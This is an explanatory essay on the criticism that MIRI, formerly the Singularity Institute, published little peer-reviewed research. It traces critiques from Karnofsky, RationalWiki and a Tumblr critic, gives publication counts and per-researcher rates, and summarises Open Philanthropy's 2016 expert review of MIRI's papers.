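# The criticism that the Singularity Institute (MIRI) produced little peer-reviewed research

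## Who said the institute published too little, and what did they mean?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a small American non-profit concerned with the dangers of AI more capable than people. Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Most people called it the Singularity Institute until it took its present name in February 2013, according to MIRI's *Transparency and Financials*. Donations fund it, and critics have long complained that it gave donors blog posts instead of the research they paid for.

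The complaint combines at least three claims, that the institute published few papers, that the papers were weak, and that it spent its donors' money badly. Evidence for one does little to support the others, because a research group can publish many poor papers or a few good ones, and a donor might reasonably fund work that never appears in a journal. Critics sometimes also said that Yudkowsky, who has no university degree, lacked the expertise to do the research. They differed considerably in which of these claims they made.

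### The institute before 2013

The institute's early tax filings gave its purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", and it kept that wording until 2006, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The institute used "Friendly" to describe a very capable AI whose goals are compatible with human interests. The founders didn't expect such a system to come about by accident, so somebody had to work out the theory first. In early 2011, staff told Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell that one of the main questions was how a program could repeatedly rewrite its own source code and keep the same overall goal.

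Karnofsky's notes of that interview also cover the institute's finances. It was spending about $500,000 a year. Over the previous year it had taken in between $500,000 and $700,000, of which $250,000, between a third and a half, came from the investor Peter Thiel. Yudkowsky earned about $80,000 and the researcher Anna Salamon $36,000.

The institute put a lot of its effort into things other than research. In 2009 Yudkowsky started Less Wrong, a group blog about reasoning well, which the institute hosted and which took over the Sequences, his long series of essays. The institute ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, at a slight profit. It housed visiting fellows for a few months at a time and was planning a summer "Rationality Bootcamp". Yudkowsky was also publishing a fan fiction serial, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. According to the *Timeline of the rationality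 community*, several of the larger donors first came across the institute through it. Blog posts also helped the institute find funding.

Whether any of this output counts as "publication" depends on academic conventions. In peer review, independent specialists check a paper before a journal or conference accepts it. Computer science conferences review papers and print them in a volume of proceedings, and a proceedings paper often counts for as much as a journal article, though a talk with no printed paper does not. A preprint or technical report is a paper that its authors post themselves, without review. MIRI's list of its publications has all of these. For 2015, it includes a paper on proof-checking software in a Springer proceedings volume, an in-house technical report on self-improving agents and a preprint on the foundations of game theory. One paper from that year came out first as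 a technical report and then in a conference's proceedings. Critics can therefore get very different totals from the same list, depending on whether they count all publications or only peer-reviewed journal articles.

### Karnofsky's one sentence

Karnofsky is the most prominent person to have remarked on the institute's output, but he had doubts about the institute before he mentioned papers. In GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), he wrote that he did not see it as a strong opportunity for a donor to do good. He explained in the comments that August that his doubts concerned the whole case for charities that try to prevent human extinction. It seemed to him that the arguments would sound equally good whatever the facts were, and he had more trust in projects with tangible results expected in the short or medium term.

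Papers came up in the 2011 interview. Karnofsky told the staff that they had little to show in the way of "impressive" things, and he named patents, publications and commercially viable innovations. The publications they did have were in philosophy, which he thought of questionable relevance. (The document is his own write-up, with corrections from two of the staff, so the wording is a reconstruction on both sides.)

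He did not think the institute's mission itself required any of these things. His reasoning treated a paper mainly as evidence about the researchers. He thought people with rare insight ought to be able to turn some of it into achievements that outsiders recognise, and that trying would hold them accountable to something besides their own intuitions.

The staff accepted the criticism about papers. They said they were already trying to publish in traditional academic journals, and they blamed the thin record partly on changes of direction. Yudkowsky, for example, had begun a programming language called Flare and then decided it was the wrong problem to work on. The staff were less sure about patents and products, because widely useful knowledge about building general AI might help somebody build the dangerous kind first. Karnofsky doubted this because he thought that, if they had real insights,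 they could market something harmless along the way, such as speech recognition or translation software.

The post that people remember is Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), which he published only on Less Wrong in May 2012. He made clear that GiveWell stood behind the decision not to recommend the institute, but that the specific arguments were his alone.

Most of those arguments concern the institute's ideas. He first objected that an AI built to maximise a "Friendly" goal would be extraordinarily dangerous even if a hundred of the world's most capable people had checked the theory behind it. He put the chance of disaster above 90%, because complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way. He also objected that the institute had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. Google Maps works out the best route and displays it, and the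 user decides whether to drive. An advanced AI might work the same way, and he thought it would be far safer if it did. Finally, he argued that the institute's picture of the future depended on many specific assumptions, and he put the chance that its distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant at over 90%.

If Karnofsky was right, publishing faster would not have helped much, because the extra papers would have been about a theory he expected to be useless.

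In the second half of the post, he asked whether the institute was the kind of organisation to bet on. He listed weak arguments, a lack of impressive endorsements, resistance to outside tests, an unearned belief in its own superior rationality, and the theft of $118,803 in 2009, more than a fifth of that year's budget. Another complaint, headed "Overall disconnect between SI's goals and its activities", includes one sentence about papers: "Its per-person output in terms of publications seems low."

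That sentence is mild, with no figure or comparison, a hedging "seems", and no mention of peer review. Karnofsky used it to support a complaint about how the staff spent their time. They seemed to him more occupied with Less Wrong posts and rationality training than with AI or its theory, and Yudkowsky appeared to be busy with books for a popular audience.

Karnofsky wanted the institute to have goals by which outsiders could measure it, and he gave "publish more papers" as an example of a goal too vague for this purpose. He proposed better endorsements and "benign but objectively recognizable innovations" instead, preferably innovations with commercial value. He would have accepted successful businesses, prestigious awards or clear innovations as evidence of unusual rationality.

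He ended with a section on what might change his mind. He promised to read up to 50,000 words of replies that the institute had officially approved, and said that more impressive achievements or endorsements might also persuade him. He did not mention papers. A very good one would presumably have counted as an achievement, since he had listed publications among impressive things the year before, but nothing in the section suggests that a longer list of publications would have been enough.

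On money he was much blunter than on papers. He thought that withholding donations would probably serve the institute's mission better than giving, and he suggested that donors who cared about the cause put their money in a fund for later use. That advice rested on the arguments and the doubts about competence taken together, with the publication rate as a very small part of the second. (Four years later Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that grew out of GiveWell and that Karnofsky went on to lead, recommended a $500,000 grant to the institute in spite of "strong reservations" about its research.)

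### Muehlhauser's reply

Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, had seen a draft and told Karnofsky that the complaints were either correct, especially about past organisational competence, or incorrect but not yet answered in clear writing. His full answer, *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* (2012), followed in July.

Muehlhauser found the complaint about goals and activities "pretty easy to answer". He said the institute had mostly built a movement because, until very recently, it had lacked the means to form a research team. A team would need at least a few million dollars a year and enough able, altruistic mathematicians who cared about the problem. Less Wrong, the fan fiction and the Singularity Summit were ways of finding both. Before giving this answer, he quoted Karnofsky's paragraph but stopped just before the sentence about publications, so he neither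 disputed nor accepted that sentence.

Elsewhere in the reply he came close to accepting the criticism. He compared the institute with the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), the philosopher Nick Bostrom's research group at Oxford University, which he said had "lots of peer-reviewed papers". The Singularity Institute, he wrote, "lacks FHI's publishing productivity and its university credibility". But he said it was flexible enough to hire people and try projects that a university would not. He also thought that the Sequences and the Harry Potter serial had done more to make people aware of the risk than clear academic papers normally would.

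This is a decent defence of blog posts as publicity. It is a weaker defence of them as a way to work out a theory, the other half of the institute's purpose, because attracting readers doesn't solve mathematical problems. On the theory, Muehlhauser's defence was that the work had yet to begin on any scale. As an example of the backlog, he said that he, Paul Christiano, Carl Shulman and Nick Beckstead had outlined a paper on the basic case for worrying about AI but had not had the resources to write it.

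It is harder to say how far lack of money explains the record. In a comment under Karnofsky's post, Muehlhauser himself rejected it as an excuse for the institute's administrative failings, such as going for years without a donor database or a strategic plan. "Money wasn't the barrier to doing many of those things", he wrote, and he blamed a gap in rationality instead. An organisation that badly run might well have published little on a larger budget. But lack of money may have limited research more than administration, since hiring research mathematicians costs more than setting up a donor database, and a few million dollars a year was several times the institute's budget.

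The institute has since described the period differently. In an appeal to donors, MIRI (2025) said technical research was its main focus from 2000 to about 2022. Muehlhauser's account is more trustworthy for the years up to 2012, because he was running the institute at the time, he was conceding something to a critic, and his account fits the list of projects that staff had given Karnofsky a year earlier. This affects the criticism, since low output from an organisation that was mostly recruiting is a different failing from low output by a full research team, though a donor who believed he was paying for research might not care about the difference.

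### Kruel and the offer of peace

Karnofsky thanked Alexander Kruel, a blogger who wrote on Less Wrong as XiXiDu, for comments on his draft. Kruel was a far more persistent critic than Karnofsky. By his own account, the quarrel began in 2010 over something he thought was wrong, and he then found that he could not stop.

Kruel's *Breaking the vicious cycle* (2014), posted on Less Wrong in November, offered to end the fight, partly because it was affecting his blood pressure. He said he would place a counter-statement from MIRI, of any length, at the top of any of his blog posts. He also said that he had never deliberately lied, but that his posts very likely contained misrepresentations because he had written most of them in a hurry.

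Muehlhauser was not sure that MIRI wanted to write such statements. He said that some of Kruel's criticism was fair, but that Kruel also attacked positions nobody held and dug up embarrassing things Yudkowsky had written at sixteen. Kruel deleted a page of Yudkowsky quotations and a post about Yudkowsky's personality, and Muehlhauser thanked him.

Yudkowsky was harsher and gave Kruel two options. Kruel could head all his posts with a notice of regret that called Yudkowsky "a decent and honest person with no ill intent", or he could delete the site and withdraw from the subject, in which case Yudkowsky would stop mentioning him. If Kruel did neither, Yudkowsky would tell anyone who asked that Kruel was pursuing a "one-sided vendetta". Kruel removed or rewrote many posts, put a version of the notice on his "about" page and deleted his recent Reddit comments. Yudkowsky took this as a possible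 sign of good faith, agreed that a notice on the relevant posts would be enough, and promised not to speak ill of Kruel unless something new came up.

The complaints that Kruel restated in that exchange were about donations and credibility, not the number of papers. He defended the page of quotations by saying that Yudkowsky was "actually asking people for money" and that his predictions were giving a whole research field a bad name. Kruel may well have written about publications in the preceding four years, but no such passage in his own words has turned up, and the settlement removed much of the record. It would be unsafe to attribute the criticism about publications to him based only on what others say.

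### RationalWiki, Gerard and Reddit

The familiar version of the criticism, which specifically mentions peer review, comes from RationalWiki, a volunteer-written website that aims to refute pseudoscience, usually by mocking it. Its editors made the criticism in two articles. The versions below are from March 2021.

RationalWiki's *LessWrong* article made this criticism in a section on finances. It said that MIRI spent its funds on paying its officers and on research, yet had published nothing in a peer-reviewed journal before 2012. It counted three articles in 2012, one in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* and two in the *International Journal of Machine Consciousness*, and said neither journal was comparable to more prestigious ones such as *Artificial Intelligence*.

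This one passage makes all three claims, about quantity, quality and money. The claim about quantity is the most precise that any of these critics made, but it covers only journals, so it could be true of an institute that had reviewed papers in conference proceedings. The editors based the claim about quality on the names of the journals and did not discuss what was in the articles. They gave Yudkowsky's salary as about $80,000 and left the reader to draw the conclusion about money.

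The same article summarizes Karnofsky's post in six points, none of which is about publications. Even hostile readers seem not to have taken his sentence about per-person output as one of his main findings.

RationalWiki's *Eliezer Yudkowsky* credited Yudkowsky with some fiction, "a large pile of blog posts" and a surprisingly well-funded organisation that had produced "fewer papers in a decade and a half than a single graduate student" does during a physics doctorate. It added that the student's papers would be peer-reviewed, but gave no publication count for either the institute or the student. "A decade and a half" dates the comparison to around 2015, so it was some years out of date by 2021.

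Much of the rest of that article is about expertise. The editors wrote that Yudkowsky had no training in his field and almost no accomplishments, and that he was "almost entirely unpublished outside of his own foundation and blogs". That last remark is about Yudkowsky's own publications, which are a poor measure of the institute's output because, as the same editors noted, other people joined from about 2008 and wrote most of its papers. Yudkowsky's expertise was also criticized without any mention of papers. Somebody started the Less Wrong thread *Discussion* to ask for help answering the taunt that he posed as an AI researcher and probably "hasn't written so much as an Eliza bot", an imitation of a very simple 1960s chatbot. The poster did not say where the taunt came from.

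No statement about the institute's publications, on RationalWiki or elsewhere, has been firmly traced to David Gerard, a Wikipedia administrator who also looked after RationalWiki's computer systems and edited it more than 30,000 times. *Reliable Sources* (2024), a profile by TracingWoodgrains, described him as the main editor of the RationalWiki article on Less Wrong, but many people edit a wiki article, so this doesn't show that he wrote any given line. The profile is openly hostile to Gerard, and TracingWoodgrains admitted to strong opinions, but it quotes his early work at some length. In his first version of the article, Gerard called most of Less Wrong's posts very interesting and Yudkowsky "pretty [d---] smart and clueful". He complained there of a personality cult, but not about papers.

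There is even less evidence from Reddit. TracingWoodgrains mentioned SneerClub, a forum there that exists to make fun of the Less Wrong community, where a jibe about unpublished research would have been welcome. But no Reddit comment with a known author and date has been found that shows how anyone there worded the charge, and Kruel deleted his own comments. A critic on Tumblr who had a doctorate in physics counted the papers, and part of his case survives in Slate Star Codex's *Tumblr on MIRI* (2014).

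## How much did it publish, and was that little for its size?

The Tumblr critic called himself su3su2u1 and worked in machine learning. In October 2014 he went through the publications on MIRI's website and counted six peer-reviewed papers and 13 conference presentations since its founding. He called this "horribly unproductive". He said that most people who finish a physics doctorate individually publish that many papers in about half the time, and estimated that MIRI fell short by roughly a factor of ten. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist, collected the argument on his blog, Slate Star Codex, along with his own replies and those of two others. One of those two, Rob Bensinger, worked for MIRI, and Alexander had done odd jobs for it some years earlier.

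The lack of citations bothered su3su2u1 more than the number of papers. He said that almost nobody in academia cited MIRI's work, apart from MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute citing each other. He also said that one of his own physics papers had more citations than all of MIRI's peer-reviewed journal articles combined.

He said that if MIRI's outreach was supposed to get AI researchers working on its ideas, citations were a direct record of which researchers were doing so. The others seemed to think he was making a point about prestige, that citations bring status and status makes researchers listen. He saw praise from Stephen Hawking or a bestseller by Nick Bostrom as only a means of getting researchers to work on MIRI's ideas, and he saw no reason to measure the means when he could measure the end. He took the same view of the able doctoral students who were said to have worked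 with MIRI. They published little while they were there and didn't seem to cite it afterwards, so an outsider couldn't tell what they had done.

I think counting citations is a sound but crude way to measure attention. Alexander pointed out that Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig devoted three pages of their widely used AI textbook to the idea that success in AI might end the human race, and cited Yudkowsky. That counts as one citation, though a great many students must have read it. su3su2u1 also gave no citation totals for MIRI, so his comparison is hard to check.

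### The replies

Alexander's main answer was that MIRI had hardly been trying to publish mathematics. Until 2013 it had mostly done outreach and "strategic" research on questions such as when advanced AI might arrive. In April 2013 Muehlhauser announced that it would cut back on outreach and turn to the mathematics of Friendly AI. Before this change, he had given Karnofsky the same defence, that MIRI had been focusing on building a movement.

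su3su2u1 replied that he had heard the institute's speakers, well before 2013, describe Friendly AI research as its main purpose and claim to be uniquely able to do it. The tax filings mostly support him. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the stated mission from 2007 was to develop safe, self-modifying AI, support novel research and foster a research community. The filings first mentioned raising awareness in 2013, the year the institute cut back its outreach. Its website in 2008 did list education and outreach beside research, so it hadn't hidden them. But a donor who thought he was paying for research had good grounds for thinking so.

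Another reply was that no journal covered what would happen if machines rapidly outgrew human intelligence, and that researchers in a tiny field inevitably cite one another. Alexander said the same was true of his own work on a psychiatric screening questionnaire, which three or four teams studied and cited. This explains the narrow circle of citations fairly well for the strategic work but, as Alexander conceded, much less well for the mathematics, because logicians have journals. su3su2u1 had found MIRI's papers on Löb's theorem, a result about what a formal system can prove about its own proofs, interesting and apparently correct, but complained that nobody had sent them to a journal.

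Bensinger blamed a shortage of people. MIRI wanted a full-time science writer to turn results into papers but didn't have one. Yudkowsky was very slow at formal writing, Paul Christiano was busy elsewhere, and the two newest researchers needed training. su3su2u1 doubted that help was so hard to find, since he had recently got four computer science graduate students to work for a few days in return for pizza and beer. A few days' contract work is very different from writing up somebody else's theorem, so his example doesn't prove much. Still, by explaining why there were few papers, Bensinger conceded that there were few.

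The most combative reply came from some members of New York's rationalist community, who held that researchers judged by their papers end up working to produce papers. They argued that MIRI's donors had freed it from that pressure, so it had no reason to publish for the sake of publishing. Alexander had some sympathy. He thought his questionnaire study would have taken two hours if he had only had to do the study itself, but he was spending weeks on ethics forms.

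Mathematicians don't fill in ethics forms, though, and writing is a large part of their research. Ilya Shpitser, whom MIRI hosted as a visiting researcher that year, commented under the post that counting papers was silly because it tempts people to split their work into as many papers as possible. But he also called mathematics left at the level of a blog post or white paper "half-baked", since writing out a proof often reveals serious problems. A research mathematician using the name Jadagul said that a "surprising and sad number of proofs" fail between the sketch and the finished document. He thought journal publication mattered less than a careful write-up, and that MIRI needed careful write-ups more than anyone because it maintained that making an AI safe required proving theorems, not just good intuitions.

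I think this is the best argument in the exchange, and it doesn't depend on citation counts. MIRI could have answered it by finishing its drafts, even without submitting them to a journal. One draft, by Christiano and three colleagues, proposed a way around a classic theorem that a formal language can't define its own notion of truth. Bensinger said in 2014 that Christiano was working on a publishable version, but MIRI still lists the paper as a draft.

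### The agenda of December 2014

Muehlhauser had heard that AI researchers, once persuaded that the problem mattered, were asking what their students could work on. MIRI published its answer, the research agenda *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (2014), on 23 December 2014, two months after the Tumblr exchange (MIRI, *Our new technical research agenda overview*, 2014). Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein, the two new researchers Bensinger had mentioned, wrote the agenda.

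Soares and Fallenstein used chess to argue that theory should come first. No computer can search every possible game, but in 1950 Claude Shannon described how one with unlimited time could, by working back through the tree of moves. Programmers then knew what their practical shortcuts were supposed to approximate. Soares and Fallenstein wanted the same kind of description for general intelligence before anyone built it, and they sorted the open problems into three groups.

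The largest group is about designing an agent that reliably pursues whatever goal it has. It covers four topics:

- **Realistic world models.** Standard theory treats an agent as separate from its surroundings, receiving signals from outside. A real machine is part of the world it is trying to predict.
- **Decision theory.** In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both do worse if both betray. Suppose a program plays against an exact copy of itself. The copy is bound to make the same move, so cooperating gets the better result. Standard causal reasoning holds the copy's move fixed and recommends betrayal anyway. A better theory has to decide what counts as a copy, for example if the opponent makes the same choice only 98% of the time.
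- **Logical uncertainty.** Somebody drops a ball into a box containing an elaborate machine. An observer may know exactly how the machine works and still be unable to work out which chute the ball will leave by. Ordinary probability theory assumes that anyone who knows the mechanism also knows the result.
- **Vingean reflection.** An agent may want to build a successor cleverer than itself. It can't check every action of the successor in advance, and if it reasons that the successor is sound because both of them think alike, it runs into Gödel's theorem on the limits of formal systems.

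The next group of problems concerns tolerance of human error. The simplest is to design an agent that turns itself off when somebody presses a shutdown button, but has no reason to cause or prevent the press. The last group concerns learning what people value. An agent trained on examples of happy humans, labelled as good, might conclude that people want human-shaped things that look happy, and build many smiling animatronic dolls.

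MIRI's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* lists six papers and an annotated bibliography that accompanied the overview. Four of the papers each covered one topic in the largest group, and the other two each covered one of the remaining groups. Only three of the six reached a conference or workshop. A shortened version of the decision theory paper appeared in the proceedings of a 2015 conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI). The paper on the shutdown problem went to a 2015 workshop at AAAI, a large AI conference, and the one on learning values went to a 2016 workshop at IJCAI, another large AI conference. The other three papers and the bibliography remained technical reports. The overview was published as a chapter in a Springer book in 2017.

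Soares and Fallenstein had deliberately chosen "uncrowded" problems that few other people were studying. This was sensible for a small charity, but it made few citations almost certain at first. That choice weakens su3su2u1's measure for the years just after 2014, though less so for the decade before.

### The count from 2000 to 2017

The table below sorts the articles in MIRI's own publication list. Each item appears once, under the type and year of the most formal version available by the end of 2017. A paper that MIRI lists as "presented" at a conference counts as a proceedings paper if that conference publishes its papers. The workshop column also includes two talks from 2009, and the last column covers technical reports, working papers and drafts.

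| Year | Journal articles | Proceedings papers | Workshop papers and talks | Book chapters | Preprints and reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2009 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 2010 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 2011 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2012 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 2013 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 16 |
| 2014 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| 2015 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| 2016 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 7 |
| 2017 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
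| **Total** | **10** | **21** | **10** | **8** | **54** |

RationalWiki counted the institute's journal articles correctly, but it left out nine proceedings papers and three book chapters that the institute published before 2012.

su3su2u1's figures look different beside the table too. Up to the end of 2014 the list has 13 proceedings papers, the same as his number of conference "presentations". He didn't say how he counted, so this may be a coincidence. If it isn't, his 13 presentations were printed conference papers, and the institute had about 19 publications by his own reckoning instead of six. Nineteen in 14 years is still not many.

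How low MIRI's output was depends on how many researchers it had. MIRI's *2014 review* (2015) lists one full-time technical researcher at the start of 2014. For one researcher, 19 papers is not ten times too few, even by su3su2u1's own standard of a couple of solid papers a year from a good graduate student. However, other staff and visiting fellows wrote many of the papers, and the institute had been raising money as a research organisation all along. The small number of researchers was also a large part of what its critics disliked.

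MIRI's change of direction in 2013 gives a rough test of Alexander's defence. If MIRI had published little mathematics because it was busy with other things, it should have produced more afterwards. It did, but mostly in self-published reports. MIRI counted ten technical papers or reports for 2013 and 14 for 2014. Seven of those for 2013 were unusually short and written straight after a December workshop, and one of those for 2014 was a series of blog posts. None of the ten journal articles up to 2017 reports a result on the agenda's problems. They cover subjects such as AI forecasts, arms races and, in one case, embryo selection.

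The conferences did get better. In 2015 Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar published a paper at a conference on theorem-proving software, with a machine-checked proof that each system in an endless chain of reasoning systems can trust the next, under certain conditions. Two papers in 2016 appeared at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI), a more prestigious venue than MIRI was used to. MIRI had set itself the goal of a few high-quality publications in elite venues, and Malo (2016), in *2015 in review*, rated its progress as "moderate (but not great)". (Malo Bourgon was the institute's chief operating officer.)

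### Papers per researcher

Soares, who became executive director in 2015, later said that MIRI had put out only ten papers on its technical agendas between January 2015 and March 2016. He was explaining why it had so few to choose from when it picked papers for outside review. Ten papers in that period is a rate of about eight a year.

Malo gives the months in which researchers joined. Over those 15 months, Yudkowsky and Fallenstein worked throughout, Patrick LaVictoire for about 13 months, Jessica Taylor for eight, Andrew Critch for seven and Scott Garrabrant for four, which makes 62 person-months. Soares moved from research to management during 2015. If he did six months of research, the total is 68 person-months, or about 5.7 person-years. Ten papers in that time is about 1.8 per person per year.

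MIRI received $1,584,109 in contributions in 2015. If it spent about as much as it received, and continued at the same rate in early 2016, it spent about $2 million over the 15 months, or about $200,000 a paper.

Neither figure is very reliable. Soares's ten papers presumably include some that were unreviewed. MIRI's list has only four proceedings papers from those months, which gives 0.7 per person-year and about $500,000 each. The staff also weren't the only authors. MIRI was paying outside research associates, including Kumar, and had three interns. If they contributed four person-years together, which is a guess, the rate for all ten papers falls from 1.8 to about one per person-year.

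The cost per paper is even less informative, because the same money paid for six summer workshops, a three-week fellows programme, an office move and support for 36 events run by local groups. Donors had earmarked $80,480 of it for AI Impacts, a separate forecasting project. Some of the papers reported work from 2014 or earlier, and several results from 2015 were published later or not at all.

Gregory Lewis, who had criticized MIRI's lack of tangible accomplishments since 2012, found that groups such as Norwegian computer scientists published roughly 0.5 to 1 paper per person-year, a range that includes 0.7. He thought MIRI was about on par if one counted its peer-reviewed technical work, though he called the comparison very broad. It still has some value because it came from a critic, and it is far from su3su2u1's factor of ten.

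Another participant in the same discussion objected that people were counting talks and technical reports as publications. The objector said MIRI's page showed no conference publications for 2017 and mainly technical reports for 2016. Someone replied that one of the 2016 papers was in the UAI proceedings. The objector accepted this but said that a few papers in two or three years was still poor for an effective research group, and that groups with much smaller grants produced more.

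The objector was right about the distinction but partly misled by MIRI's wording. The list describes the UAI papers, and a 2017 paper at a conference on reasoning about knowledge, only as "presented", although both conferences print their papers. The rate is still low when these papers are counted as published. The table has four proceedings papers and no journal articles for 2016 and 2017 together. MIRI's *2016 in review* (2017) says hiring slowed after the team had doubled to six. If the team stayed near six for both years, four papers come to about 0.3 per person-year, below the bottom of Lewis's range. One of the four was by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, neither of whom was on MIRI's full-time research staff.

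Some of the gap is due to publication delay. Critch posted his paper on cooperation between programs that can read each other's source code in 2016, and it appeared in *The Journal of Symbolic Logic* in 2019. A decision theory paper that Soares and Ben Levinstein presented in 2017 came out in *The Journal of Philosophy* in 2020, and Ryan Carey's 2017 preprint appeared at a conference the following year. Adding those three papers brings the rate for 2016 and 2017 to about 0.6, just inside Lewis's range.

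## What did experts find when they read the papers?

The number of papers doesn't measure their quality. Open Philanthropy made the most thorough attempt to assess that in a 2016 review, while it was deciding how much money to give MIRI.

MIRI chose five papers or results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy. Open Philanthropy had asked MIRI to favour work by newer staff, because it wanted to know what MIRI's next hire might contribute. Open Philanthropy also wanted to avoid older papers that Paul Christiano might have helped write, because he was one of its four technical advisers. The others were Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford, Christopher Olah of Google Brain and Dario Amodei of OpenAI.

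Two advisers read each of the four written papers. Eight anonymous outside reviewers, seven computer science professors and one graduate student, reviewed the same four. MIRI hadn't yet written up the fifth result, logical induction, and wanted it kept confidential, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, Open Philanthropy's program officer for AI risk, assessed it. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand how MIRI's research was supposed to make AI safer. At the end, staff and advisers met for a day to compare their impressions.

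The advisers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", with one exception. They thought the papers together were about what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years, and that a supervised student would do substantially better.

The experts also doubted that the problems in MIRI's 2014 agenda were crucial to making AI safe. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.

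### What the reviewers wrote

Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains five outside reviews and four by advisers. The exception was Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar's paper on theorem-proving software.

Because of Gödel's theorem, a program that must prove its next version safe before installing it can't simply trust proofs made in a system exactly as strong as its own. Fallenstein and Kumar got around this by giving each version slightly stronger assumptions than its successor, using axioms that certain enormous sets exist. A version that assumes four such sets can trust one that assumes three, which can trust one that assumes two. The chain can be any length, but someone has to choose that length at the start.

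The outside reviewer thought Fallenstein and Kumar had produced the first working demonstration of its kind in a general-purpose logic, and estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project. The reviewer's main complaint was that the pair hadn't tried it on an actual program that updates itself.

One adviser called MIRI's best-received paper the most impressive work they knew of from the institute, but still rated it "less promising than usual" as safety research. This adviser expected future AI systems to reason mostly by rules of thumb, so a difficulty about formal proofs might never come up. The other adviser who reviewed the paper thought it was about as promising as other safety proposals.

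The other two papers were about logical uncertainty. One reviewer gave the example of a digit of pi that nobody has calculated. A sensible person would give the statement "this digit is 7" a probability of about one in ten, but standard probability theory allows only zero or one.

"Inductive Coherence", by Scott Garrabrant and three colleagues, sets conditions that such probabilities should meet as a computer works through more and more proofs, and gives an algorithm that meets them. An outside reviewer couldn't see why these were the right conditions, and pointed out that anyone who stopped the algorithm early would have no idea how close its estimate was to the final one. An adviser found the paper better written than most conference submissions but wanted research closer to real systems, such as double Q-learning, which corrects a popular learning algorithm's tendency to overrate its options.

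The last paper, on online learning, is about predicting the results of computations when the answers arrive after longer and longer delays. One outside reviewer said that any competent graduate student could derive its main results "in a day or two". The other thought an expert would need a couple of weeks, and perhaps a month or two to write a correct proof. This reviewer found several gaps in the proof of the main theorem, though they could probably be repaired.

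Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*, agreed that the proof was "a bit lax", and his colleague Jessica Taylor posted clarifications. Mathematicians had warned MIRI about this problem in 2014 and urged it to write out its proofs in full. But the reviewer had overlooked part of the paper when asking why it ignored the simplest standard method. Soares replied that one section gives an example designed to make that method fail.

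### Why Open Philanthropy gave money anyway

Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more full-time researchers, but decided against it because of doubts about the research. It felt it could have defended any figure from nothing to $1.5 million, and chose $500,000 for one year, about a quarter of MIRI's budget, because it thought that sum best signalled its attitude.

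Open Philanthropy still gave MIRI a grant, partly because it didn't fully trust its own verdict. Few people were clearly qualified to judge the work, and Christiano, the adviser who had thought about such questions longest, was also the most optimistic about it. Staff and advisers generally agreed that MIRI deserved some support for its early writing on how to give an AI the right goals, which went back to at least 2001. Open Philanthropy also hoped that MIRI's new machine learning programme, announced that May, would go better. Part of the grant was compensation for the time MIRI's senior staff had spent on the review.

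Besides its worries about the research, it thought MIRI's undiplomatic communication had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the problem, or afraid of being associated with it.

Most of Open Philanthropy's reasons for the grant had little to do with the quality of the papers. It more or less accepted the reviewers' verdict and still thought MIRI was worth funding.

On 6 September 2016, the day MIRI announced the grant, Karnofsky, by then Open Philanthropy's executive director, published *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*. He said he had gone from being a sceptic of funding work on AI risk to an advocate of it. His longer version, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*, explains how. In 2012 he had assumed that any topic so important would have experts, and that if they ignored MIRI they must have good counterarguments. His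 best guess was that these involved his own distinction between tools and agents.

He moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked in AI. Their colleagues mostly seemed uninterested in MIRI's topics or afraid of looking unserious, and didn't seem to have concrete reasons to dismiss the risk. He expected AI researchers to ignore or pan Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which made much the same arguments as MIRI, and was greatly surprised when it was well received. He also saw no AI researcher criticise the book with an argument like his tool argument. He concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise, and that the silence of experts was therefore much weaker evidence than he had thought.

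Karnofsky had changed his mind about the problem, and he also thought MIRI had become better run since 2012. But he shared his colleagues' doubts about the research.

### What Soares had predicted

MIRI (2016) called the reviews "generally negative" and most of the criticisms reasonable. The reviews weren't a great surprise. Before they began, Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation for Open Philanthropy, had asked Soares to estimate how outside reviewers would rate each paper.

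| Paper | Bad | Middling | Good | What outside reviewers thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Inductive Coherence" | 20% | 60% | 20% | Mostly unexcited |
| Online learning | 35% | 57% | 8% | Negative |
| "Optimal Predictors" (unfinished draft) | 40% | 35% | 25% | Very mixed |
| Theorem proving | 25% | 65% | 10% | Impressed |

Soares warned that he hadn't thought hard about these numbers. They were about right for the weaker papers but too low for the theorem-proving paper, which he had expected most reviewers not to understand.

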